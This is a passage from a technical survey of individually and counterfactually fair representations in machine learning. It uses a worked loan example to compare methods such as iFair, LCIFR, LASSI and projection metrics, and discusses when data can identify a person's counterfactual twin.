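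exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where d is a weighted sum of squared differences between features. The person's representation is the list of these probabilities, and the decision depends on nothing else.

Suppose a lender uses two prototypes, (40, 10) and (50, 15), and gives every squared difference a weight of 0.01. Ana is at distance 0 from the low prototype and 1.25 from the high one, so she maps to them with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. Carl's probabilities are reversed. If the low prototype has an approval probability of 0.4 and the high one 0.9, Ana's chance of a loan is 0.51 and Carl's is 0.79.

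Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the feature weights to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype
- the error in reconstructing people's records from the prototypes
- the error in predicting the outcome

The prototypes above do badly on the first quantity, because members of Ana's group tend to be closer to the low one. If both groups share the same feature weights and distribution of noise terms, we can work out which prototypes would remove the difference. With two prototypes, a person's probabilities depend only on the difference between the person's distances to them. The squared terms in salary and savings cancel, leaving a fixed combination of the two figures. The groups differ by a shift of (10, 5), and the only combinations this shift does not change are multiples of salary − 2 × savings.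 As before, this coordinate is the same for Ana, Ben and Carl, so they receive identical representations.

The accuracy term discourages a combination that counts savings against an applicant, so in practice training settles on a compromise.

Zemel and colleagues also let the feature weights differ between groups, so the same record can have a different representation depending on the person's group. They argue that high grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport may predict it in another. On the Adult census data, the weights for men and women differed most on never having married, which counted for more among women. Separate weights make the method more flexible, but a regulator might object if a lender gave marital status more weight when comparing women than when comparing men.

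Zemel and colleagues tested the method on Adult, on 1,000 German credit records with age as the protected attribute, and on 147,473 patients whose hospital stays they wanted to predict. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression and two earlier methods for reducing discrimination. Overall, the prototypes gave the best combination of small differences between groups and fairly high accuracy. On Adult, the groups' average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. When they reused the Adult representation to predict age, accuracy fell by less than 7 per cent compared with direct prediction, while the difference between the sexes fell by more than 97 per cent.

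They measured individual fairness by consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours in the original data. Their method scored highest on all three datasets. But the neighbours were chosen using the recorded features, so treating Ana like Ben raises the score, while treating her like Carl does not.

### Preserving distances between qualifications

*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) kept the prototypes but dropped the requirement that groups have similar averages. It was motivated by cases like a search for a "brand strategist" on the German job site Xing. The top ten results contained a reasonable mix of men and women, but two candidates whom Lahoti and colleagues considered very similar ranked fifth and thirtieth. The man in fifth place scored 139 for work experience and 25 for education, while the woman in thirtieth place scored 123 and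 56. An employer who cares about education might not consider them similar.

iFair minimises

λ Σ_i ‖x_i − x̃_i‖² + μ Σ_{i,j} (d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x*_i, x*_j))².

Here x_i is a person's full record, x̃_i is its representation, and x*_i is the record without the protected attributes. The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises any difference between the distance separating two people's representations and their distance on non-protected features alone. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the terms. Domain experts decide which attributes are protected, and training adjusts how much each feature counts in the distance d.

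Ana and Ben have the same salary and savings, so iFair is designed to give them the same representation. Ana and Carl are some distance apart unless both features have zero weight, and the second term penalises a representation that brings them closer. The Lipschitz condition allows a lender to treat distant people alike, but iFair discourages this. Lahoti and colleagues accept that experts should ideally consider features closely tied to a protected attribute, as neighbourhood is to race, but say that experts' specifications usually don't cover this.

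The iFair paper compares iFair with the original data and with the 2013 prototype method. The table gives the results with both methods tuned to balance predictive quality and consistency. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and measure | Original data | 2013 prototypes | iFair |
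|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| COMPAS, AUC | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, consistency | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Adult, accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Adult, AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Adult, consistency | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| German credit, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| German credit, AUC | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| German credit, consistency | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

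Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair is fairer than the older method at little or no loss in predictive quality. The accuracy figures support this, but the AUC figures do not. On Adult, iFair's consistency was 0.01 higher than the older method's, but its AUC was 0.11 lower. Its accuracy of 0.78 is weak evidence of predictive quality, because most people in the data earn less than the income threshold and a model can be right about them without distinguishing high earners from low earners. When iFair was tuned for consistency alone, it still had an accuracy of 0.76 on Adult, with an AUC of 0.52.

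In the ranking test on Xing, consistency rose from 0.93 to 1.00, but the average precision of the top ten fell from 1.00 to 0.76. Consistency was again measured among neighbours on the non-protected features, which is the notion of similarity that iFair was trained to preserve.

### Certifying a regulator's rule

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduces LCIFR, a method in which a regulator writes an explicit rule for who counts as similar. A data producer then trains an encoder, the network that turns records into vectors. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on those vectors and does not need to know the rule.

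In their main example, two people are similar if all their categorical features except race match and no numerical feature differs by more than a fixed tolerance. The encoder f should then satisfy

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every similar pair x and x′. The left side is the largest difference between the two vectors in any coordinate. Training alternates between searching for a similar pair that breaks the inequality and adjusting the encoder to bring that pair closer.

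Training alone does not guarantee success, so LCIFR checks each person separately.

1. The producer calculates ε, the largest coordinate difference between the person's vector and the vector of anyone similar, including people who are not in the data.
2. The consumer tries to prove that the classifier gives the same decision for every vector within ε of the person's own. If the proof succeeds, the person has a certificate.

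Suppose a regulator counts applicants as similar if their salaries and savings each differ by at most 2, whatever their group. The encoder adds the two figures, so Ana's vector is 50. Anyone similar to her has a total between 46 and 54, so ε is 4. If the lender approves totals of 45 or more, Ana receives a certificate. If the threshold is 49, she does not, because the lender would refuse some people similar to her. The certificate covers Ben and Dan but not Carl, whose total is 65.

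The table compares LCIFR with the same kind of network trained without the fairness term. Health is the patient-record dataset that Zemel and colleagues also used. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and rule | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, categorical features | 83.3 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Adult, categorical and numerical | 83.3 | 81.3 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
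| COMPAS, categorical and numerical | 65.6 | 63.7 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| German credit, categorical and numerical | 76.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| Health, categorical and numerical | 80.7 | 80.7 | 24.7 | 97.3 |
| Law school, categorical and numerical | 84.4 | 84.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

LCIFR greatly increased the certified share, usually with a small loss of accuracy, although accuracy on German credit fell six points. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the weak law school result to the low weight they gave the fairness term there. The percentages are lower bounds because the region within ε may contain vectors that don't represent anyone similar to the person being checked, so a person can fail the check even though the classifier treats everyone similar to them alike.

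If similarity is defined by a numerical tolerance, a lender who approves some applicants and refuses others cannot expect to certify everyone, because people just either side of the decision boundary count as similar. A certified share of 97.6 per cent means that few people in the test data were within the tolerance of that boundary.

The encoder enforces the regulator's similarity rule, so the result is only as fair as that rule. Ruoss and colleagues concede that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build bias into it. They tried a rule that used quantiles of certain features to counter the subordination of one social group to another. A regulator could count Ana as similar to Carl by comparing each applicant's rank within their own group, but would have to decide that this is the right comparison.

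### Similar faces

Rules about individual features are impractical for photographs, because a small change in lighting can alter almost every pixel. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) instead use a generative model, a network that can produce new images. Their method, LASSI, uses a model called Glow, which converts an image into a vector and back without losing information.

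To vary an attribute such as pale skin, they average the vectors of faces labelled with it and subtract the average for faces without it. This gives a direction a. For an image with vector z, the similar faces are those with vectors

z + t × a, where −ε ≤ t ≤ ε.

In the loan example, the same calculation subtracts the average salary and savings inside Ana's group from the averages outside it and gives the direction (10, 5). With ε = 1, the people similar to Ana lie on a line from (30, 5) to (50, 15). Carl is at one end, so he counts as similar to Ana under this notion without any structural equations. The person at the other end has the salary and savings that Ben's twin would have. Ana would therefore count as similar both to her own twin and to someone much worse off.

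LASSI certifies a decision in four steps.

1. The producer trains an encoder to give all the faces on the line nearly the same representation.
2. The producer adds random noise to the position along the line and records the resulting representations. The centre of a small ball containing at least half of them becomes the smoothed representation. This procedure, centre smoothing, gives an upper limit on how far the smoothed representation can move for any similar face.
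3. The consumer adds noise to that representation many times and takes the most frequent classification. This is randomised smoothing. The more one-sided the vote, the further the representation can move without changing the result.
4. If the distance in step 3 is greater than the limit in step 2, all the similar faces receive the same classification, with a confidence of at least 98.9 per cent in the main experiments.

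For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 and one of two classes receives 99 per cent of the votes, the safe distance is 2.5 × 2.33, or about 5.8.

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, and on FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial categories. Certification takes up to six seconds per image, so they used 312 test images from CelebA and 343 from FairFace. The baseline was an encoder trained without the fairness term.

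| Task and attribute varied | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, pale skin | 86.3 | 85.9 | 0.6 | 98.0 |
| Smiling, pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| Earrings, pale skin | 81.3 | 85.0 | 24.3 | 98.5 |
| Older or younger than 30, race | 69.0 | 72.0 | 5.7 | 95.0 |
| Nine age groups, race | 42.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 65.9 |

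The ordinary model's 0.6 per cent makes it look much less fair than it was. When Peychev and colleagues checked only the two ends of each line for pale skin, that model gave both the same answer as the original face in 78.4 per cent of cases, compared with 99.6 per cent for LASSI. Most of the gain in the table is therefore in the fairness they could prove. LASSI was also less accurate, at 85.9 per cent, than ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that they trained directly on the photographs, which reached 90.9 per cent.

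The choice of direction matters at least as much. Faces with pale skin may also differ from other faces in age, make-up or lighting, and a difference of averages includes those differences too. Peychev and colleagues therefore tried other ways to compute the direction. For pale skin and smiling, the ordinary model's certified share was 0.6 per cent with the difference of averages, 34.0 per cent with a direction from a linear classifier, and 89.0 per cent with one designed to separate skin tone from correlated features. The lengths of the lines also differed between these tests, so direction may not explain the whole change. Still, a regulator who specifies only "similar except for skin tone" has not given enough detail to determine whether this model is fair.

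A test on artificial images, where the right answer is known, supports the certificates. The 3D Shapes dataset shows each object from 15 angles. The models were trained to identify an object's colour from images in which colour and angle were correlated. The ordinary model was right 32 per cent of the time and changed its answer with the angle for 69.3 per cent of objects. LASSI was always right, changed its answer for 0.3 per cent of objects, and certified none of those. The same check can't be done on CelebA because it has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that Glow may leave out faces that a person would consider similar.

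### Removing a sensitive direction

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start with an embedding, a vector φ that a trained model has already computed for each person, word or image. They estimate the directions in which embeddings vary with a protected attribute and ignore all differences along them. The squared distance between two people is

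(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ (I − P) (φ₁ − φ₂).

The matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only its component in the sensitive subspace, the space those directions span, so I − P removes this component before the distance is measured.

In the loan example, let φ be the pair (salary, savings) and take (10, 5) as the only sensitive direction. Scaled to length 1, it is s = (2, 1)/√5. The projection matrix P is ssᵀ, so

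I − P = (1/5) × [[1, −2], [−2, 4]].

If two applicants differ by p in salary and q in savings, the squared distance between them is (p − 2q)²/5. Carl differs from Ana by (10, 5), so their squared distance is (10 − 10)²/5 = 0. Dan differs from her by (0, 2), so their squared distance is 16/5 = 3.2, a distance of about 1.8. The table also includes Ida, who is outside the group, earns 90 and has savings of 35.

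| Applicant | Difference from Ana | Plain distance | Distance after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | (0, 2) | 2 | about 1.8 |
| Carl | (10, 5) | about 11.2 | 0 |
| Ida | (50, 25) | about 55.9 | 0 |

Ida is at distance zero from Ana although she earns more than twice as much. The projection removes every difference in the direction (10, 5), including differences that group membership did not cause. A causal fair metric with equal weights corrects only for the group's deduction and puts Ida about 40.8 from Ana. The loss is extreme here because the applicants have only two features, so removing one direction leaves a single coordinate. An embedding with hundreds of coordinates keeps much more information, but it can still lose relevant differences that lie in the sensitive subspace.

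Someone also has to identify that subspace. Mukherjee and colleagues offer two methods, both of which need examples of who is comparable. One of them, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples, assumes that their embeddings differ mainly because of protected attributes, and finds the directions in which they vary most. Given the pair Ana and Carl, it finds the direction (10, 5). Given Ana and Dan, it finds the direction of savings, and the resulting distance ignores savings.

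EXPLORE uses pairs of people that have been labelled comparable or not. It models the probability of the label "comparable" as 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the squared distance between the two people. The probability is 1 when d is zero and about 0.24 when d is 2. EXPLORE then finds the matrix that makes the observed labels most probable. It handles mixed or inconsistent examples better than FACE does, but FACE makes better use of large groups whose members really are comparable.

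For FACE, Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated metric. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other depends on how much the supposedly comparable examples differ in relevant ways, and adding more examples of the same quality does not reduce it.

Mukherjee and colleagues' first experiment used word embeddings, which place words with related uses close together. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were. The researchers treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York as comparable, since a system that screens CVs should not favour one name over another. They then tested for seven racial, gender and age-related associations, all of which were statistically significant under ordinary distance. EXPLORE and FACE with 50 directions each removed five. In one of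 the tests on racial names, the size of the association fell from 1.36 to 0.33 with FACE and 0.62 with EXPLORE. The harmless association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones remained strong. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male words and the arts with female words, perhaps because the examples contained only names.

In the second experiment, they applied EXPLORE to Adult and used the resulting metric in SenSR, a training method that guards against the worst change to the data within a given fair distance. Ordinary training had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for high and low earners) of 82.9 per cent, and its prediction stayed the same in 84.8 per cent of cases when marital status changed. With EXPLORE and SenSR, the figures were 79.4 and 96.6 per cent. With SenSR's original metric, they were 78.9 and 93.4 per cent.

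In this experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues labeled pairs by income instead of asking people to judge them. They called a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and called two people incomparable if one earned more and the other less. A woman whose employer underpaid her might therefore be comparable only to men with low incomes. Comparing Ana to Ben has the same problem, but here the comparison depends on the outcome that the model has to predict.

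The projection formula works with any embedding, including one from the last hidden layer of a text or image network. A lender could therefore compare applicants' letters by their embeddings after removing directions associated with race or sex. The word experiment shows why the lender should not use the raw distances, and that removing one kind of association, learned from names, does not necessarily remove another.

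### Hiding a group without matching its members

Several of these methods are designed to prevent anyone from recovering group membership from a representation. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) train a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from the representation, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. They link different adversary objectives to different group measures, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates. They wanted to protect people when a third party uses the representation for an unknown task.

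If each person has the same representation as their counterfactual twin, and the noise terms have the same distribution in both groups, the representation is independent of group membership. But a representation can be independent of group membership and still match the wrong people. Suppose that U1, the noise term for salary, is symmetric around zero, and a model represents everyone outside Ana's group by U1 and everyone inside it by −U1. The two groups have the same distribution of representations, so no adversary can tell them apart, but the model matches high earners in one group with low earners in the other. For example, a member of Ana's group who earns 50 has U1 = 10 and is represented by −10, the same as Ben, who earns 40. Her twin would earn 60 and be represented by 10.

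Requiring the model to predict repayment accurately would discourage a complete reversal, but smaller mismatches can remain. For instance, a model that represents people by their rank within their group hides membership just as well. It would still match Eva and Fay with the wrong people, because group membership changes their order.

Hiding group membership in a model's output is also different from deleting it from the input. A model that isn't given A cannot tell Ana from Ben, whatever its training objective.

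### What people still have to specify

Zemel and colleagues described their learned feature weights as a step towards eliminating the assumption of a given metric. The later methods need less detailed input than a complete metric, but each still requires a person to supply some information about similarity. The table lists this information for each method and shows whom the method would group with Ana if a lender applied it to salary and savings, as in the examples above.

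| Method | What someone supplies | Applicants grouped with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Two prototypes with equal group averages | Group labels, recorded outcomes and a form of distance | Ben, Carl and Ida |
| iFair | A list of protected attributes and a form of distance | Ben |
| LCIFR | A rule for who is similar | Ben and Dan |
| LASSI | A generative model, attribute labels and a length for the line | Ben and Carl |
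| Projection | Examples of comparable people | Ben, Carl and Ida |

The claim that representations replace a hand-specified metric is weakest for iFair and LCIFR. iFair compresses records while approximately preserving a distance on features chosen by experts, and LCIFR starts from a rule written by a regulator. Both are useful for applying an existing notion of similarity to new people and tasks, but they don't learn that notion from data. The claim is stronger for FACE and EXPLORE, which start from human judgements of comparability, because people can often tell that two cases are comparable without being able to write down a formula. Pairwise fair representations also start from judgements about particular pairs.

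Recent surveys largely keep this division of labour. In 2026, Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe an individually fair representation much as iFair does, as one that approximately preserves distances on non-sensitive features. They also describe a counterfactual version of individual fairness that changes the protected attribute and holds all other features fixed. In the loan example, this version compares Ana with Ben, since her salary and savings stay the same. They warn that individual fairness may perpetuate inequality if the features or the metric reflect historical bias, and note that deployed systems still use it less than group fairness.

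### Whether fair latent factors need a causal model

A stronger claim made for some representations is that they recover latent factors, the hidden sources of a person's record, free from the influence of the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues object that any such claim needs counterfactual assumptions. A factor can have no statistical association with the group and still have been different if the person had belonged to the other group.

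Kusner and colleagues criticize the variational fair autoencoder, a neural network that Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2015. It assumes that a record X depends on the protected attribute A and a latent factor U, and it infers U from X and A. As Kusner and colleagues describe it, a penalty then makes the inferred U roughly the same for both values of A, given the same record. They argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

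In the loan example, Ana and Ben have the same record, but the structural equations give her noise terms of (0, 0) and him (−10, −2). If the causal model is right, a penalty that makes Ana's and Ben's latent factors equal would undo a correct inference. The penalty also would not bring Ana closer to Carl, whose record is different, or repair the causal model if it is wrong.

One reply is that many representations are not meant to recover latent causes. LCIFR is designed only to make a classifier treat people alike when they are similar under the regulator's rule, and one can check whether it does so without a causal model. The objection would apply if the regulator also claimed that the encoder had revealed applicants' true merit. Zemel and colleagues can similarly defend equal group averages as a goal in itself, but they could not then infer that a person and their twin have the same representation.

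Another reply is that causal assumptions are very hard to test. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with data from interventions on every variable. A developer may reasonably ask why they need an untestable causal model before they can use a representation that works well on measurable criteria. Kusner and colleagues answer that a causal model at least makes its assumptions explicit, and that researchers should treat it as provisional and revise it when new data contradict it.

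This answer is convincing when a developer calls a latent factor fair, because calling it fair implies a claim about how group membership has affected the record. It is less convincing when people can agree directly on which cases are comparable. For example, people don't need structural equations to agree that two CVs should not receive different scores because of the applicants' names. The case of Ana and Carl is harder, because a lender who calls them comparable has to explain why Ana's lower salary and savings should not count.

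## Whether data can determine who is similar

So far, the equations in the loan example have been given, and under them Carl is Ana's twin. A real lender has only records and perhaps the results of some experiments. Several sets of equations can fit the same data yet give the same person different twins.

### Two models of the same salaries

Suppose the noise term U1 is symmetric around zero, so that a value of 6 is as likely as a value of −6. The salary equation used so far then has a rival:

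shift model: salary = 50 − 10A + U1

reversal model: salary = 50 − 10A + (1 − 2A) × U1

The two models have the same salary equation outside the disadvantaged group, where A is 0. Within the group, the shift model adds U1 and the reversal model subtracts it. Because U1 is symmetric, salaries in the group have the same distribution under both models, centred on 40. If the savings equation also stays the same, no one could distinguish the models, even with unlimited records of group, salary and savings.

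Experiments could not distinguish the two models either. If someone assigned group membership at random, both models would predict the same salaries in each group. If someone set every salary to 45, the salary equation would no longer apply, and savings would respond identically in both models.

Take Eva again, but suppose she now earns 46. She belongs to the group, so the calculation runs as follows.

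| | Shift model | Reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| Eva's noise term | 46 − 40 = 6 | 40 − 46 = −6 |
| Her twin's salary | 50 + 6 = 56 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

A lender who requires a salary of 50 refuses Eva. The refusal violates counterfactual fairness under the shift model, where the lender would have approved her twin, but not under the reversal model, where the lender would have refused her twin too.

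The reversal model could describe a real labour market. Suppose the group is women, U1 is assertiveness, and employers reward assertiveness in men but penalise it in women. Because Eva is unassertive, she earns more than most women, but she would earn less than most men if she were a man.

The two models are the ends of a continuum described by ρ, the correlation between what people earn inside the group and what the same people would earn outside it. If the two salaries jointly follow a normal distribution with equal spread, the expected salary of Eva's twin is 50 + 6ρ. In the shift model ρ is 1, and in the reversal model it is −1. When ρ is 0, Eva's good salary doesn't help predict her twin's. Nobody appears in both groups, so every value of ρ fits the data equally well.

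The two models agree on every distance within a group but disagree on most distances between groups. Ana's case doesn't show this disagreement, because she earns exactly her group's average, so her noise term is 0 and Carl is her twin under both models. She is also 6 away from Eva under both, if their savings terms match, because reversing the sign of everyone's noise term within a group preserves the size of the differences between them. A man outside the group who earns 56 is at distance 0 from Eva under the shift model and 12 under the reversal model. Dwork and colleagues had expected something like this when they wrote that comparisons across groups might require human insight.

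### How general the problem is

*Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that two measures of a protected attribute's effect are not identifiable from observational data, even if the analyst knows the full causal graph. The first is the effect of changing the attribute for a single person, with every noise term fixed. The second is the average of that effect over everyone who shares a given record. The result assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the attribute affects the outcome through at least one intermediate variable, such as salary. Both measures depend on how a person's outcomes under the two values of the attribute are related, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

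Some averages are identifiable under the same conditions. The lender can estimate the average effect of membership on the whole population, on one group, or on people who share a feature that membership does not affect, such as age. The lender could learn, for example, that membership costs people of Eva's age 10 on average. The average effect on people of her age who also earn 46 is not identifiable, except in trivial cases where membership has no effect.

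Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the result with a company that sets pay. Men perform one point worse on average, and a biased executive adds one point to men's pay. In one model, the two effects cancel for every employee, so each would earn the same as a member of the other sex. A second model reverses the sign of the noise term in performance for one sex. It has the same graph and produces the same records, but changing an employee's sex now changes their pay by twice the size of that noise term. No one can tell from the records whether the company satisfies counterfactual fairness or violates it for almost everyone.

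Ehyaei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the causal fair metric. They state that if the protected attribute has at least one descendant, no amount of data is enough to estimate the metric without the true structural equations, even with a causal graph. If the attribute has no descendants, a person's twin is the same record with the attribute changed.

The proof uses two models with three variables, the first of which is the protected attribute. The models agree on the graph, the observational data and the outcome of every possible intervention. A person with the record (1, 0, 0) has the twin (0, 0, 0) in one model and (0, 0, N) in the other, where N is the largest value the third variable can take. N can be any size, so there is no general limit on how much models that fit equally well can disagree.

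The example proves that a graph and experiments are not enough to find the twins. However, an analyst does not always need to know the exact equations, because weaker assumptions can be enough.

Both results reflect a wider theorem about Pearl's three levels of causal question. Models that agree on everything at one level generally do not have to agree at the next (Chen and Du, 2025, *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*). Two models can therefore agree on the results of every experiment and still disagree about counterfactuals.

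More powerful machine learning does not remove the difficulty. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) warn developers who train neural networks to reproduce a dataset and then use them as structural equations. In their example, a coin toss decides each person's condition, and an unobserved variable U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The outcome after heads is U. The outcome after tails is U − 1 in one model and −U in another, and both models spread these outcomes evenly between −1 and 0. Someone with an outcome of −0.2 after tails would have had 0.8 after heads under the first model and 0.2 under the second. A network could learn either model and fit the data perfectly, so neither more data nor a better fit can show which model is right.

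A lender who uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute does not need to know anyone's twin. A lender needs the equations to compute a twin, measure a causal distance, or check an existing rule that uses salary.

### Assumptions that single out a twin

To get a unique answer, an analyst has to restrict the equations. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study invertible equations, from which abduction recovers the noise term exactly. Their class includes several common models:

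- additive noise, as in the shift model
- location-scale models, where the causes can also stretch or shrink the noise
- post-nonlinear models, which apply an invertible function to an additive model's result

Exact recovery is not enough by itself, since the reversal model also allows it. Tan, Chen and Du (2026) make this point in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* with almost the same example, in which a noise term changes sign when its cause does.

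A condition called monotonicity rules out such reversals. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state that the twin is unique if the noise term is independent of the outcome's causes and the outcome always rises, or always falls, with the noise, whatever values those causes take. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give a short proof for smooth distributions. They replace each model's noise terms with their ranks, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. If two models fit the same data, an increasing function must turn one model's ranks into the other's. The only increasing function that keeps the spread even leaves every rank unchanged, so the models agree on every twin.

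The calculation is then the rank matching described earlier. If F₁ gives the share of Eva's group who earn no more than a given salary, and F₀ does the same outside the group, her twin earns

F₀⁻¹(F₁(46)) = 56.

*Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) credits this way of identifying an unobserved outcome to the economists Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997). Chen and Du extend the idea to whole models. The data determine every counterfactual if the analyst knows the causal order, the noise terms are independent, and each variable is monotone in its own noise term. The loan model has this form, with salary first in the causal order and savings second.

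These conditions are also assumptions about people, and *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) separates two of them. Homogeneity means that each person keeps the same noise value in every condition. Strict monotonicity means that a higher noise value always moves the outcome in the same direction. Suppose Eva's extra 6 comes from contacts among employers in her own community. She might not have those contacts if she were outside the group, in which case homogeneity would fail. The assertiveness example satisfies homogeneity but violates monotonicity, because the trait stays the same while employers respond to it differently.

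| Assumption | What it says about people | Eva's twin | Can group records refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Membership costs everyone the same amount | 56 | Yes, if salaries have a different shape or spread in the two groups |
| Location-scale | Everyone stays equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations | 56 | Yes, if the shapes differ |
| Monotonicity | Everyone keeps their rank | 56 | No |
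| Reversed ranks | The best paid in one group would be the worst paid in the other | 44 | No |
| Exact recovery only | Each salary reveals one noise value | Not unique | No |

The last column assumes that salary is continuous and that membership has no hidden common cause with it. An increasing function can map any such salary distribution onto any other, so no dataset could rule out monotonicity. More restrictive assumptions can be tested in more ways, which is how Rosenblatt and Witter could reject the additive model of the law school data. If they had allowed any increasing function, the test on each score alone could not have rejected the model.

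*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) relies on comonotonicity, the assumption that people's outcomes in the two conditions rise and fall together, and shows that it is weaker than strict monotonicity. The paper also proves that the opposite assumption, which corresponds to the row for reversed ranks, identifies the unobserved outcomes, so obtaining a single answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

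Tan and colleagues look for a condition that permits reversals. For models that fit the same data, they require the translation between the models' noise terms to be the same in every context. The translation between the shift and reversal models keeps U1 unchanged outside the group but changes its sign inside it, so the pair fails the condition. The condition identifies exactly what goes wrong, but it does not show which model an analyst should discard.

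In simulations by Tan and colleagues, a method that assumes monotonicity predicted counterfactuals with a mean squared error of 0.0017 when the assumption held and 0.73 when the effect of the noise term reversed at a threshold. Their method, which allows reversals, reduced the second error to 0.16.

Better experiments would not fill the gap. Random assignment shows how outcomes are distributed in each condition, but each participant experiences only one condition. For an attribute that can change, such as marital status, a researcher could follow the same people before and after a divorce. That would provide useful evidence about whether people keep their rank, but treating it as a test of monotonicity would require assuming that nothing else about them changed in the meantime.

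### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst who distrusts these assumptions can report the whole range of answers that fit the data. Suppose the lender records only whether each applicant's salary is high or low, and approves every applicant with a high salary and no one else. In Ana's group, 40 per cent have a high salary, compared with 70 per cent outside it, and no hidden common cause affects both group membership and salary. Each person is then one of four types.

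| Salary inside the group | Salary outside the group | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | q |
| High | Low | 0.4 − q |
| Low | High | 0.7 − q |
| Low | Low | q − 0.1 |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the data don't narrow it further. Among group members whom the lender refused, the chance that it would have approved their twin is (0.7 − q)/0.6, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, so an auditor can call these refusals unfair without knowing q. Among members whom the lender approved, the chance that it would have approved their twin is q/0.4, which ranges from 0.25 to 1, so the auditor cannot tell whether these people would have done just as well outside the group or much worse.

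If the auditor assumes that nobody would earn less outside the group, q is 0.4 and the chances become 0.5 and 1. Each value is the end of its range that is most favourable to the lender. In this example, the assumption that gives a single answer also gives the mildest finding of unfairness.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They list every way each variable could respond to its causes, as the table does for salary, and treat the shares of these response types as unknowns. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest counterfactual effects that shares consistent with the data can produce. The analyst supplies the causal graph but no equations, and the method allows hidden common causes. Narrowing the resulting bounds requires more data or further assumptions.

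The method requires variables with a limited number of values, and the number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has four response types if it has one yes-or-no cause, and 256 if it has three.

Wu and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1. They call a decision fair if the whole range lies between −0.1 and 0.1, unfair if it lies entirely above 0.1 or entirely below −0.1, and undecided otherwise. They apply this test to the Adult census data, with seven attributes reduced to two values each, and look at eight groups of people with the same age band, education level and marital status.

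| Verdict | Number of groups | Range of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 4 | 0.15 to 0.19; 0.25 to 0.29; 0.39 to 0.47; 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Fair | 1 | −0.04 to just under 0.10 |
| Undecided | 3 | −0.13 to 0.11; −0.07 to 0.20; 0.00 to 0.16 |

These results are useful because the ranges are only between 0.04 and 0.27 wide, and an auditor who accepts the graph can reach a verdict on five of the eight groups. An earlier method gave wider ranges for most groups, but its verdict differed for only one. However, the verdicts apply to broad categories of people. Each attribute has been reduced to two values, so Eva's salary of 46 is just "high" or "low", and the range describes everyone with the same simplified record.

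Hidden common causes can make the bounds almost useless. In a test on artificial data with a hidden common cause, all four ranges contained the true effect, but each was exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, where the true effect was 0.15. The effect is the counterfactual probability minus the actual one. The data give the actual probability, so a width of 1 means that the counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

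Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, propose a method that also helps to find the causal graph. An algorithm searches for graphs compatible with the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict background knowledge. The method then repeatedly samples noise distributions and equations that reproduce the data, calculates the effect each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

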